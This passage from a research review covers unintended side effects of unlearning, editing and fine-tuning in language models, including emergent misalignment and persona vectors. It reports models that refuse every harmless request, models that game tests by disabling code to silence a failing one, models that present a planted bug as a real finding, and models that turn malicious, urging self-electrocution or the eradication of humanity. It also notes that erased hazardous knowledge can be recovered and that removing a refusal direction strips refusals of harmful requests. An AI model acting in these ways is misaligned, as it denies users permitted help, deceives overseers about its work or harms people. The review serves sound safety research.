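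The team also used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, a smaller model. Accuracy on international and professional law fell from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, while accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell even further, from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by about 4 points. Removing economics did much less damage to the related subject of econometrics, where accuracy fell from 45.6 to 41.2 per cent.

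Some of the loss in virology may be necessary, since a model that retains good knowledge of viruses might be able to infer the dangerous parts. The team still considers the loss excessive because it includes introductory material. As with a factual edit, the developer should decide before unlearning which related knowledge the model may lose.

A low score on the forget questions doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. When researchers fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity forget texts, its WMDP score recovered.

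### Accuracy at growing distance from the topic

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) replaced the division into "forget" and "everything else" with a scale of distance from a topic. They had a language model assign each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP to a topic. For example, it assigned a question about how anthrax produces its toxin to *Bacillus anthracis*. For each topic, they searched a copy of English Wikipedia for the thousand most similar articles and used each article's rank as its distance from the topic. One language model extracted facts from the articles, and another turned them into five multiple-choice questions per article. The benchmark has 352,961 questions, drawn from articles at ranks from 1 to 1,000 in steps of 5.

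For influenza B, the first 10 articles include some on other flu viruses. Articles on rhinoviruses, which cause colds, appear between ranks 50 and 100, and those on herd immunity between 250 and 500. Unrelated articles, such as one about a cyberattack on the British Library, appear beyond rank 500.

They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had already unlearned:

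- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set.
- RMU was tested both in its ordinary form and with adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations during unlearning.
- Representation noising makes the activations on harmful texts resemble random noise.
- Representation rerouting makes them perpendicular to their original values.
- ELM trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject.
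- TAR trains it to resist fine-tuning that would restore the knowledge.
- PB&J works with projections of the activations.

The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. All eight methods lowered it most at distance 1, where gradient difference and TAR cut it by more than 25 per cent relative to the original. The loss shrank with distance, but some remained beyond rank 50. It shrank smoothly with ELM, whereas gradient difference and TAR caused large losses at all distances. Representation rerouting and RMU with adversarial training did less damage, but they also removed less knowledge near the target. In general, methods that removed more knowledge near the target also caused larger losses far from it.

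The comparison also depends on when unlearning stops. Each method had eight checkpoints. Accuracy fell sharply at the early checkpoints and then partly recovered with gradient difference, but fell steadily with RMU.

Rinberg and colleagues also found the opposite failure. The models did much worse on the WMDP questions than on questions at distance 1, which suggests that unlearning had removed particular examples or phrasings more than knowledge of the underlying subject. Part of this gap may come from the tests, since experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model wrote the others. Words with several meanings also produce misleading neighbours, so the articles nearest to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, include an album and a food dye.

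The loss at large distances is also hard to interpret because the same article can be close to one removed topic and far from another, and the benchmark counts it at both distances. An article at rank 500 for anthrax might be at rank 3 for influenza, and the model has unlearned both topics. Counting the article twice flattens the curve and makes the damage appear to spread further than it does. Measuring each article's distance from the nearest removed topic would avoid the problem.

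The ideal curve is also unclear. Most people would want a large loss of accuracy close to the topic and almost none far away, but how quickly accuracy should recover in between depends on the purpose of the unlearning.

### Changes in behaviour

Tests of knowledge can't detect changes in how a model behaves. RMU's loss uses a random direction with no intended meaning, but it would work with other directions too. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents a concept, which they found by training a simple classifier to distinguish activations with and without the concept. They then trained the model to shift its activation on each forget text x from h₀(x) to h₀(x) + c w, where w is the concept's direction, and again used Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

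The table shows what happened to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a random direction and with one for refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Direction | Refusals of harmless requests | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| Random | 4.8 | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| Refusal | 100.0 | 31.8 | 62.5 |

The two unlearned models score almost the same on WMDP and MMLU, yet one of them refuses every harmless request in the test. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a typical phrase, such as "As an AI language model". The loss had moved the activations only on forget texts, so the effect must have spread to other inputs. The retain set probably failed to prevent this because requests to an assistant look very different from Wikipedia articles.

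Other directions also had effects that matched their concepts. A truthfulness direction raised Mistral-7B's scores on open-ended questions about common misconceptions by 12.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 for a random direction. A positive-sentiment direction reduced the share of negative film reviews that Zephyr-7B recognised as negative from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, while a random direction reduced it to 77.1 per cent. Projecting out the refusal direction on forget texts, instead of adding it, reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent.

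Unlearning with a random direction can cause damage. In one sentiment test, Mistral-7B unlearned this way answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2 per cent of positive reviews, which the original model never did. Anyone using RMU should therefore repeat it with several random directions and run the behavioural tests used for steering on each resulting model.

Dang and colleagues also added the same concept directions at run time, without changing the weights. This changed the model's behaviour but didn't selectively remove the hazardous knowledge.

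### The original model or a retrained one

All these comparisons use the original model as the baseline. The alternative is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Suppose the original model answers 80 per cent of questions on a neighbouring topic correctly, the retrained model 74 per cent and the unlearned model 65 per cent. Unlearning has lowered accuracy by 15 points. Six of those points would be lost under any method that reproduced the effect of never having seen the data, because the original model learned something about the neighbouring topic from the forget set, and the other nine are due to the unlearning method.

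In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) used this second baseline to measure what they call collateral forgetting, which is damage to examples on which retraining would have preserved performance. They worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. In the main experiment, they deleted half the couch pictures from a training set with 100 categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses that effect.

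| Pictures | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained training pictures | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| All test pictures | 72.1 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Deleted couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Retained couches | 99.7 | 66.6 | 74.6 |
| Test couches | 49.6 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

Overall accuracy again looks nearly unchanged, but on test couches gradient ascent scored 18.6 points below retraining, a loss that the missing data can't explain. The retrained model still recognised 47.4 per cent of the deleted couches because it had seen other couches, so unlearning should have aimed for about that figure, not zero. Gradient ascent left accuracy on the deleted couches too high, and it also damaged recognition of the couches that the model should have kept.

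Dolgova and Stich also used a proof for linear regression to explain why the damage is concentrated near the forget set. When gradient ascent removes a single example x_f, the expected squared error on a retained example x_q exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately a constant times (x_q · x_f)², the square of the overlap between the two examples. A retained example with an overlap of 0.6 has about four times the excess error of one with an overlap of 0.3.

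Further training on the retain set only partly repairs this. They showed that, after unlearning with random labels on the forget examples, training on all retained data can make the model's predictions on that data match those of the retrained model. The two models can still differ on a new example if its vector has a component found only in the forget examples. A developer who checks for damage on the retain set would miss this, so the test needs neighbouring examples that were not used in unlearning.

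The right baseline depends on the purpose. A model retrained without the records in question suits a request to delete personal data, where the goal is to undo those records' effect. A developer removing dangerous knowledge may need to go further, because a model that never saw certain papers might still infer their contents from other sources. Whichever baseline the developer prefers, users of the existing model will notice what they lose compared with the original. For large language models, the original is usually the only practical baseline, since full retraining costs too much.

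### A controlled test of entanglement

If damage spreads through shared structure, unlearning should do less harm in a model that keeps the knowledge being removed further apart from the knowledge being kept. Earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method, so other differences between the data or methods could have explained their results. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) varied the model instead.

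The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, used only for testing after unlearning. The retain set was everything else.

To separate biology from other knowledge, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for it. During masked training, biology articles could change only the weights in this reserved part. The researchers switched the reserved part off for a random tenth of the other articles, so the model had to learn to work without it. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual.

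The researchers applied this masking to the six models for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training steps. They then compared the final-layer activations for biology and retain articles using three statistical measures of separation. On all three, separation increased with masking, and the largest increase was between 40 and 60 per cent. Separation between the retain and adjacent sets, which the masking treated alike, also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

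They applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularisation. The last trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values. It doesn't use the forget set, and the model forgets biology because nothing in the training preserves that knowledge. None of the methods received information about the masking.

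The researchers ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They measured how much the loss on each set had risen from that model's starting point, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity on biology about 1.5 times its original value. They measured the damage to the remaining knowledge by the rise in loss on the retain set.

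| Method | Retain cost, most entangled model versus most separated models | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times higher | The models with at least 60 per cent masking clearly did better than the rest |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | The model with 20 per cent masking did as well as the most separated ones |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times higher | Same direction, but the error ranges overlap |

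The ratio for RMU compares very small amounts of damage to retained knowledge, about a hundredth of those under weight divergence. On the adjacent articles, the most entangled model again showed about four times as much damage under weighted gradient ascent. Damage under weight divergence followed the same order, though the errors overlapped, and damage under RMU followed no clear order.

Since all six models had the same training data, and each method was compared only with itself, differences in the data or the algorithm can't explain the results. Wybitul and colleagues note that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. The most obvious candidate is location, because masking also concentrates biology in a known part of each layer. The experiment also doesn't show whether the damage in the entangled models came from computations using the same concept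 or from overlapping directions.

Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. It comes from small models and one subject, so the factor of 4 may not apply elsewhere. A developer with a finished model can't choose how it was trained, but can try to estimate the damage in advance, as PreUnlearn does. Some damage may be unavoidable, because there are mathematical lower bounds on how much erasing a concept must disturb.

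### Whether it helps to know where the knowledge is

Many methods try to limit the damage by locating the weights that store the knowledge and changing only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned facts about invented authors. They used three existing methods, each of which selected the 10 per cent of MLP neurons that seemed most relevant to the forget set, and changed only the vectors these neurons write into the residual stream. In both models, selecting neurons at random gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

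The methods might have targeted the wrong location, so the researchers ran a test in which they knew the correct one. They trained all of each model's weights on the retain set, then trained only a random 10 per cent of the neurons' output vectors on the forget set. They then unlearned the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different 10 per cent. Across four unlearning methods, five random seeds and two measures, changing the correct vectors never gave a significant advantage, with all p-values above 0.3. Five seeds can't rule out a small benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

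In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and confined each group to its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. They then scored each unlearning method on how closely the weights it changed matched those that stored the forget set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. Gradient difference confined to the correct weights scored 0.915, and the model forgot the forget set well and kept most of the retain set, with a moderate drop in general ability.

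It also made the email addresses harder to recover. After further training on details of other invented people, the model leaked fewer of the forgotten addresses than models edited with any existing method. But the best existing method protected phone and driving licence numbers just as well.

Two differences may explain the disagreement. First, Lee and colleagues applied the same method in the right and wrong places, which isolates the effect of location, while Boglioni and colleagues compared their confined method with others that also had different objectives. Second, Boglioni and colleagues' models stored the retained personal details in different weights from the forgotten ones, while in Lee and colleagues' models the retain set had trained all the weights, including those that later stored the forget set. Knowing where the forget set is stored may help only if the knowledge to be kept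 is stored elsewhere, which would also fit Wybitul and colleagues' results.

The choice of layer may matter even if the choice of neurons within it does not. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes unlearning people's identities in LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text. Changing the MLP layers that causal tests had ranked highest removed much of the targeted knowledge and preserved most of the model's other knowledge. Changing random layers removed the targeted knowledge only when retention also collapsed, and changing attention removed hardly any of it. Lee and colleagues instead spread their random vectors over the whole model, so the right and wrong locations both included vectors from roughly every layer.

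*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for targeting the layers that look a fact up rather than those that later extract it, because an attacker could find another way to extract whatever remains. In Nanda's example, disabling the extraction step would stop the model from naming Jordan's sport but leave "basketball" in the residual stream, where other components could still read it.

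## Training that shifts a trait shared across tasks

Editing a fact or removing a topic involves choosing what should change, but in ordinary fine-tuning the optimiser determines this. Fine-tuning may therefore change the model's representation of the character it is playing, including how careful or honest that character is. If answers on every topic depend on that character, training on a narrow set of examples can change the model's behaviour on all topics.

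A small calculation shows why the optimiser might do this. Suppose the score of a bad answer to a coding request is n + 2p, where n is the strength of a habit specific to code and p is the strength of a general trait such as recklessness. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score, so to raise the score by 5 it adds 1 to n and 2 to p. If the score of a bad answer about money is 2p, it rises by 4, although no training example mentioned money. Adding 5 to n alone would also fit the examples, but it takes a larger change.

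### Misalignment from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The requests were ordinary, and the answers did not acknowledge the security holes, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow task to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment.

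The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, but 6 per cent were on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The rate was about 50 per cent on the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

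Two controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same kind of request did not produce the effect. When the researchers presented nearly the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the model learns something from what the code implies about its author. The second result did not hold in Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B, where models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on the original.

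### Results on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then asked it to complete 240 sentences. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after secure training and about threatening the person with a gun after insecure training. Only this model and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest tested, became misaligned with both random seeds.

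Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them not about code, and found no clear relation between model size and the spread of bad behaviour. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out test questions from the training data's domain. Their score is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

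The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this is weak evidence that newer models resist the effect. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Qwen3.8-27B, the added matrices reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, so the training may have had less influence. Gemma-4-31B had a low overall score of 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception. Ministral lost 6.7 points on ability tests, which may account for some of its high score.

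The effect can fail to show up at all in answers to the usual eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to them, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers to those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

### Features that different trainings share

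If the cause is a shared trait, training on different narrow tasks should change the same representation, and changing that representation directly should have the same effect as the training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies became broadly misaligned. For example, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on good advice or secure code did not become broadly misaligned.

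To see what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of about 2.1 million. The team ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training, tested the top thousand by steering with them, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm.

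Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice amplifies a malicious one because this makes the bad answers more probable. The character then behaves badly on other tasks as well. Results from reinforcement learning support this explanation. Rewarding bad answers also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though the model received only a single number for each answer, which carries little information about what character to play. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

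In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

The training also weakens other features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, the feature that declined most was one that is normally strongest at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested. Subtracting features of this kind from the original model did much less to make it misaligned, so losing the helpful character seems not to be enough on its own. (Anthropic describes a related direction, the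 "Assistant Axis", which it associates with helpful, professional characters.)

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a shared direction without using an autoencoder. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

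Fine-tuning on different data may also change the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked the attention heads by how far each one moved the original model along that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

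| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

These rates come from only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained in the medical version.

Nadaf identified a candidate representation before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations mostly reflected how the speaker had been described. The differences for four subjects, including code and medicine, had far more in common than chance would produce. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Projecting them out throughout fine-tuning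 on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the projection may have prevented it from learning to play any bad character, even within one subject. Projecting the same directions out after training removed only about a third of the misalignment.

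### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads so widely. The main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training amplifies a character the model already represents | Different datasets strengthen the same features, and removing these restores good behaviour |
| Weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect others | Blocking one particular set of directions makes little difference |
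| Training erodes earlier safety training | A model that never had safety training should change little |
| Training spreads to prompts that resemble the examples | Misalignment falls with distance from the training data, and different datasets produce different directions |
| Training continues for too long | The model learns the task first and becomes misaligned later |

The first two correspond to the two causes of off-target effects, a shared concept and overlapping directions. Nadaf's projection counts against the second, because blocking one set of directions prevented the misalignment. However, the narrow behaviour was lost too, which weakens this evidence. He also spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects, which should strengthen the effect if the model is inferring a general character. Misaligned answers gained more probability than the separate trainings could explain,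 but the result reversed when he included the change in the probability of good answers.

Erosion of safety training can't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless data moves a model back towards its state before alignment training, but only harmful data moved it along the misalignment direction, which is nearly perpendicular. However, Schreiber and Goldstein report that the models that started out best aligned lost the most alignment, as would be expected from erosion, though they caution that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

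The best evidence for similarity comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts and its average activation on the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero for models without the harmful training. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

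This pattern is compatible with a shared character that is more active on some prompts than on others. The shared direction doesn't always appear, however, which is harder for the first explanation to account for. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions after medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those after medical and insecure-code training had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to format, because rewriting the same material from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the misalignment it caused.

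In GPT-4o, by contrast, both code and advice activated the toxic persona feature. The directions in Olmo are differences between averages, so format may have distorted them. Olmo may also have no feature that code and advice share. Someone who finds a misalignment direction with one dataset should therefore test it on models trained with other datasets before relying on it.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, misalignment appeared only after the models had learned most of the task, on average 93 per cent at the last checkpoint before it appeared. But internal changes can come before visible ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad examples, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

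*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also considers whether the model becomes less able to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this with harmful fine-tuning that includes an added objective to preserve the original model's answers in each character. If the assistant still becomes malicious, this collapse is not necessary for emergent misalignment.

Whatever the cause of the misalignment, a small amount of further training can restore a model's scores, but the trait may remain. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore GPT-4o's scores. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a sharp improvement after 40 examples and interprets this as a sign that the effect is superficial. However, Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models passed the standard tests after such treatment, then became misaligned again when the context resembled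 their training.

### Predicting a shift with persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, partly to help developers predict such a change before training. According to their summary, *Persona vectors*, the developer supplies only the name and a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. An automated process then writes prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. The team checked each vector by steering the model with it. The "hallucination" vector, for example, made the model invent facts.

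After fine-tuning on various datasets, changes in a trait correlated strongly with movement along its vector. To predict the movement, the team compared the answers in the training data with the answers the model would have given itself:

projection difference = average of (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the activation on an answer and v is the persona vector. If the training answers average 4 units of sycophancy and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1, the difference is 3. Subtracting the model's own average discounts flattery that it already produces on some prompts, since training on that flattery would not teach it anything new.

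Projection difference predicted well which datasets would strengthen which traits. Even training on wrong answers to mathematics problems made the model more malicious, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. The measure also worked on individual examples from a large collection of real conversations. Training on the examples with the highest projection difference strengthened a trait more than training on random ones, even after a language model had filtered out those that openly displayed the trait.

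*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait changes with the character the model is playing. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as training moves the model away from that character.

### Adding the trait during training

A developer can subtract a persona vector at run time, after training. Preventative steering instead *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training examples fit best when the stream contains 5 units of the trait, and the model supplies 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own contribution to 5. If the developer adds the other 4, training doesn't need to raise the model's contribution, so the model still supplies 1 when the steering stops. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the same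 explanation.

By the same arithmetic, subtracting 4 units during training should strengthen the trait, because the model would have to supply 9 to reach 5 and would keep doing so afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt observed something like this when they steered Qwen2.5 away from the misaligned character while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent, whereas steering along random directions did not raise it. Nadaf's projection avoids the problem because it removes however much of the trait the model supplies, so the optimiser can't compensate by increasing that amount.

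*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tested the method on an ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B a thousand facts newer than its training data. Each fact appeared in 20 short conversations. The researchers reasoned that the model can't easily distinguish new facts from invented ones, since both fall outside what it has learned, so training on new facts might make it more likely to state anything it has little basis for. Hallucination did increase, so for each kind of steering, they chose the strength that returned it to its original level.

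| Method | Accuracy on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6 |
| Training without steering | 93 |
| Training, then steering at run time | 37 |
| Training with preventative steering | 79 |

At the same level of hallucination, preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, while run-time steering lowered it by 56. Run-time steering also substantially reduced accuracy on the broad MMLU exam, which preventative steering largely preserved. The methods probably differ because recalling the new facts and giving made-up answers depend on the same willingness to answer. Subtracting the vector at run time suppresses both, whereas adding it during training lets the model learn the facts without becoming more willing to guess.

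The comparison covers one small model and one trait, and its hallucination score is based on 20 questions. It also doesn't show whether the model could use the new facts in further reasoning, something many factual edits fail to support.

The researchers also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which would not have strengthened any of the traits on their own. MMLU accuracy barely changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. In the arithmetic above, the developer has added more of the trait than the data require, so training lowers the model's own contribution to compensate. The model may also have become harsher or less willing to answer, as can happen when steering reduces sycophancy at run time, and MMLU would not detect either change.

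### Training that is meant to spread

A developer may want narrow training to change a model's behaviour everywhere. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to do this with counterfactual reflection training, which teaches a model what to say if someone interrupts its work and asks it to reflect. If the model silently reasons with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, changing the report should also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts.

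The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks and stopped it partway through each one. By then it had sometimes done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test. They then added a question like "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection on the task, and its prompt included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. Only the reflection's tokens counted towards the loss, so the training never rewarded better behaviour in the task itself.

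The result was tested in two scenarios, neither of which prompted the model to reflect. In one, the model has to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The dishonesty score runs from 0 for admitting what happened to 1 for presenting the planted bug as a real finding. In the other, the model plays a professional whose instructions contain a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk. It scores 0 if it refuses and tells the user, and 1 if it promotes the aim.

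After the training, J-lens vectors (directions tied to single words) for terms such as "honestly" and "ethical" were more active in the test prompts, before the model wrote anything. To check whether these vectors caused the improvement, the team ablated 176 of them in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test and model | Score without ablation | Score with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug, original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
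| Planted bug, reflection-trained model | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim, original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim, reflection-trained model | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In the second test, the ablation made the original model more deceptive too. The reflection-trained model was better than the original by 0.33 without the ablation and by 0.25 with it, so only about a quarter of the gain clearly depended on these vectors. The rest may depend on words not on the team's list or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

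Both tests measure honesty in situations where honesty is plainly right. Developers who use this training should also check cases where the same tendency would be unwelcome. For example, the second test rewards the model for revealing hidden instructions to the user, but many businesses give models harmless, confidential instructions.

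## Forecasting side effects before intervening

Projection difference lets a developer estimate, before fine-tuning, which traits a dataset will strengthen. Researchers have sought similar forecasts for fact edits, steering and unlearning. To be useful, a forecast has to take less work than making the change and testing the result, and it has to be accurate on cases that weren't used to build it. Most of the studies below report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts all cases in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

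### Gradient similarity for fact edits

The gradient of a fact has one number for each weight in the model: how fast the probability of the answer rises as that weight increases. If an edit moves the weights a small step η along the gradient of fact x, the probability of the answer to another fact y changes by about

η (∇P(x) · ∇P(y))

This is the first-order rule applied to weights. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* turns it into a score called GradSim:

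GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question and a is its answer before the edit. The cosine leaves out the lengths of the gradients, so it doesn't show how large a change will be. ROME and MEMIT don't simply follow the gradient, so the score needs to be tested on them.

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with both methods, using facts from RippleEdits. For facts that should change after an edit, the Pearson correlation between GradSim and the improvement in the model's answers was as high as 0.85. But the results formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if the score predicts little within either.

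The score also helps explain some failures. After being edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a fact and its negation were very similar, so the edit carried over where it should not have. Editing a fact in one language hardly helped Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, answer in the other, and the similarity between the gradients for the two languages was close to zero. The abstract attributes both failures to low similarity, which is wrong for negation. Models also answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for that answer than to the gradient for "Arabic".

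The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. GradSim may therefore help an editor predict when a required consequence will fail to appear, but its usefulness for predicting off-target effects is doubtful.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found a similar difference across five editing methods. Facts that already moved together in weight space before the edit were more likely to change together when they should, but moving together was less strongly linked to unwanted changes. Unwanted changes were more common when the facts to be preserved had keys close to the edited fact's key, as the spill formula for ROME suggests. These findings are also correlations, since nobody varied the closeness of the keys experimentally.

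### Comparing activations instead

Another score takes less compute than GradSim and better predicts side effects on facts that the edit did not target. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) run the model on each fact only as far as the last of the layers thought to store facts. They take the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token and compute the cosine similarity between the vectors for two facts. This needs no gradients and was 2.7 times as fast as GradSim. It also stores only one vector per fact, whereas GradSim stores a number for every weight it covers.

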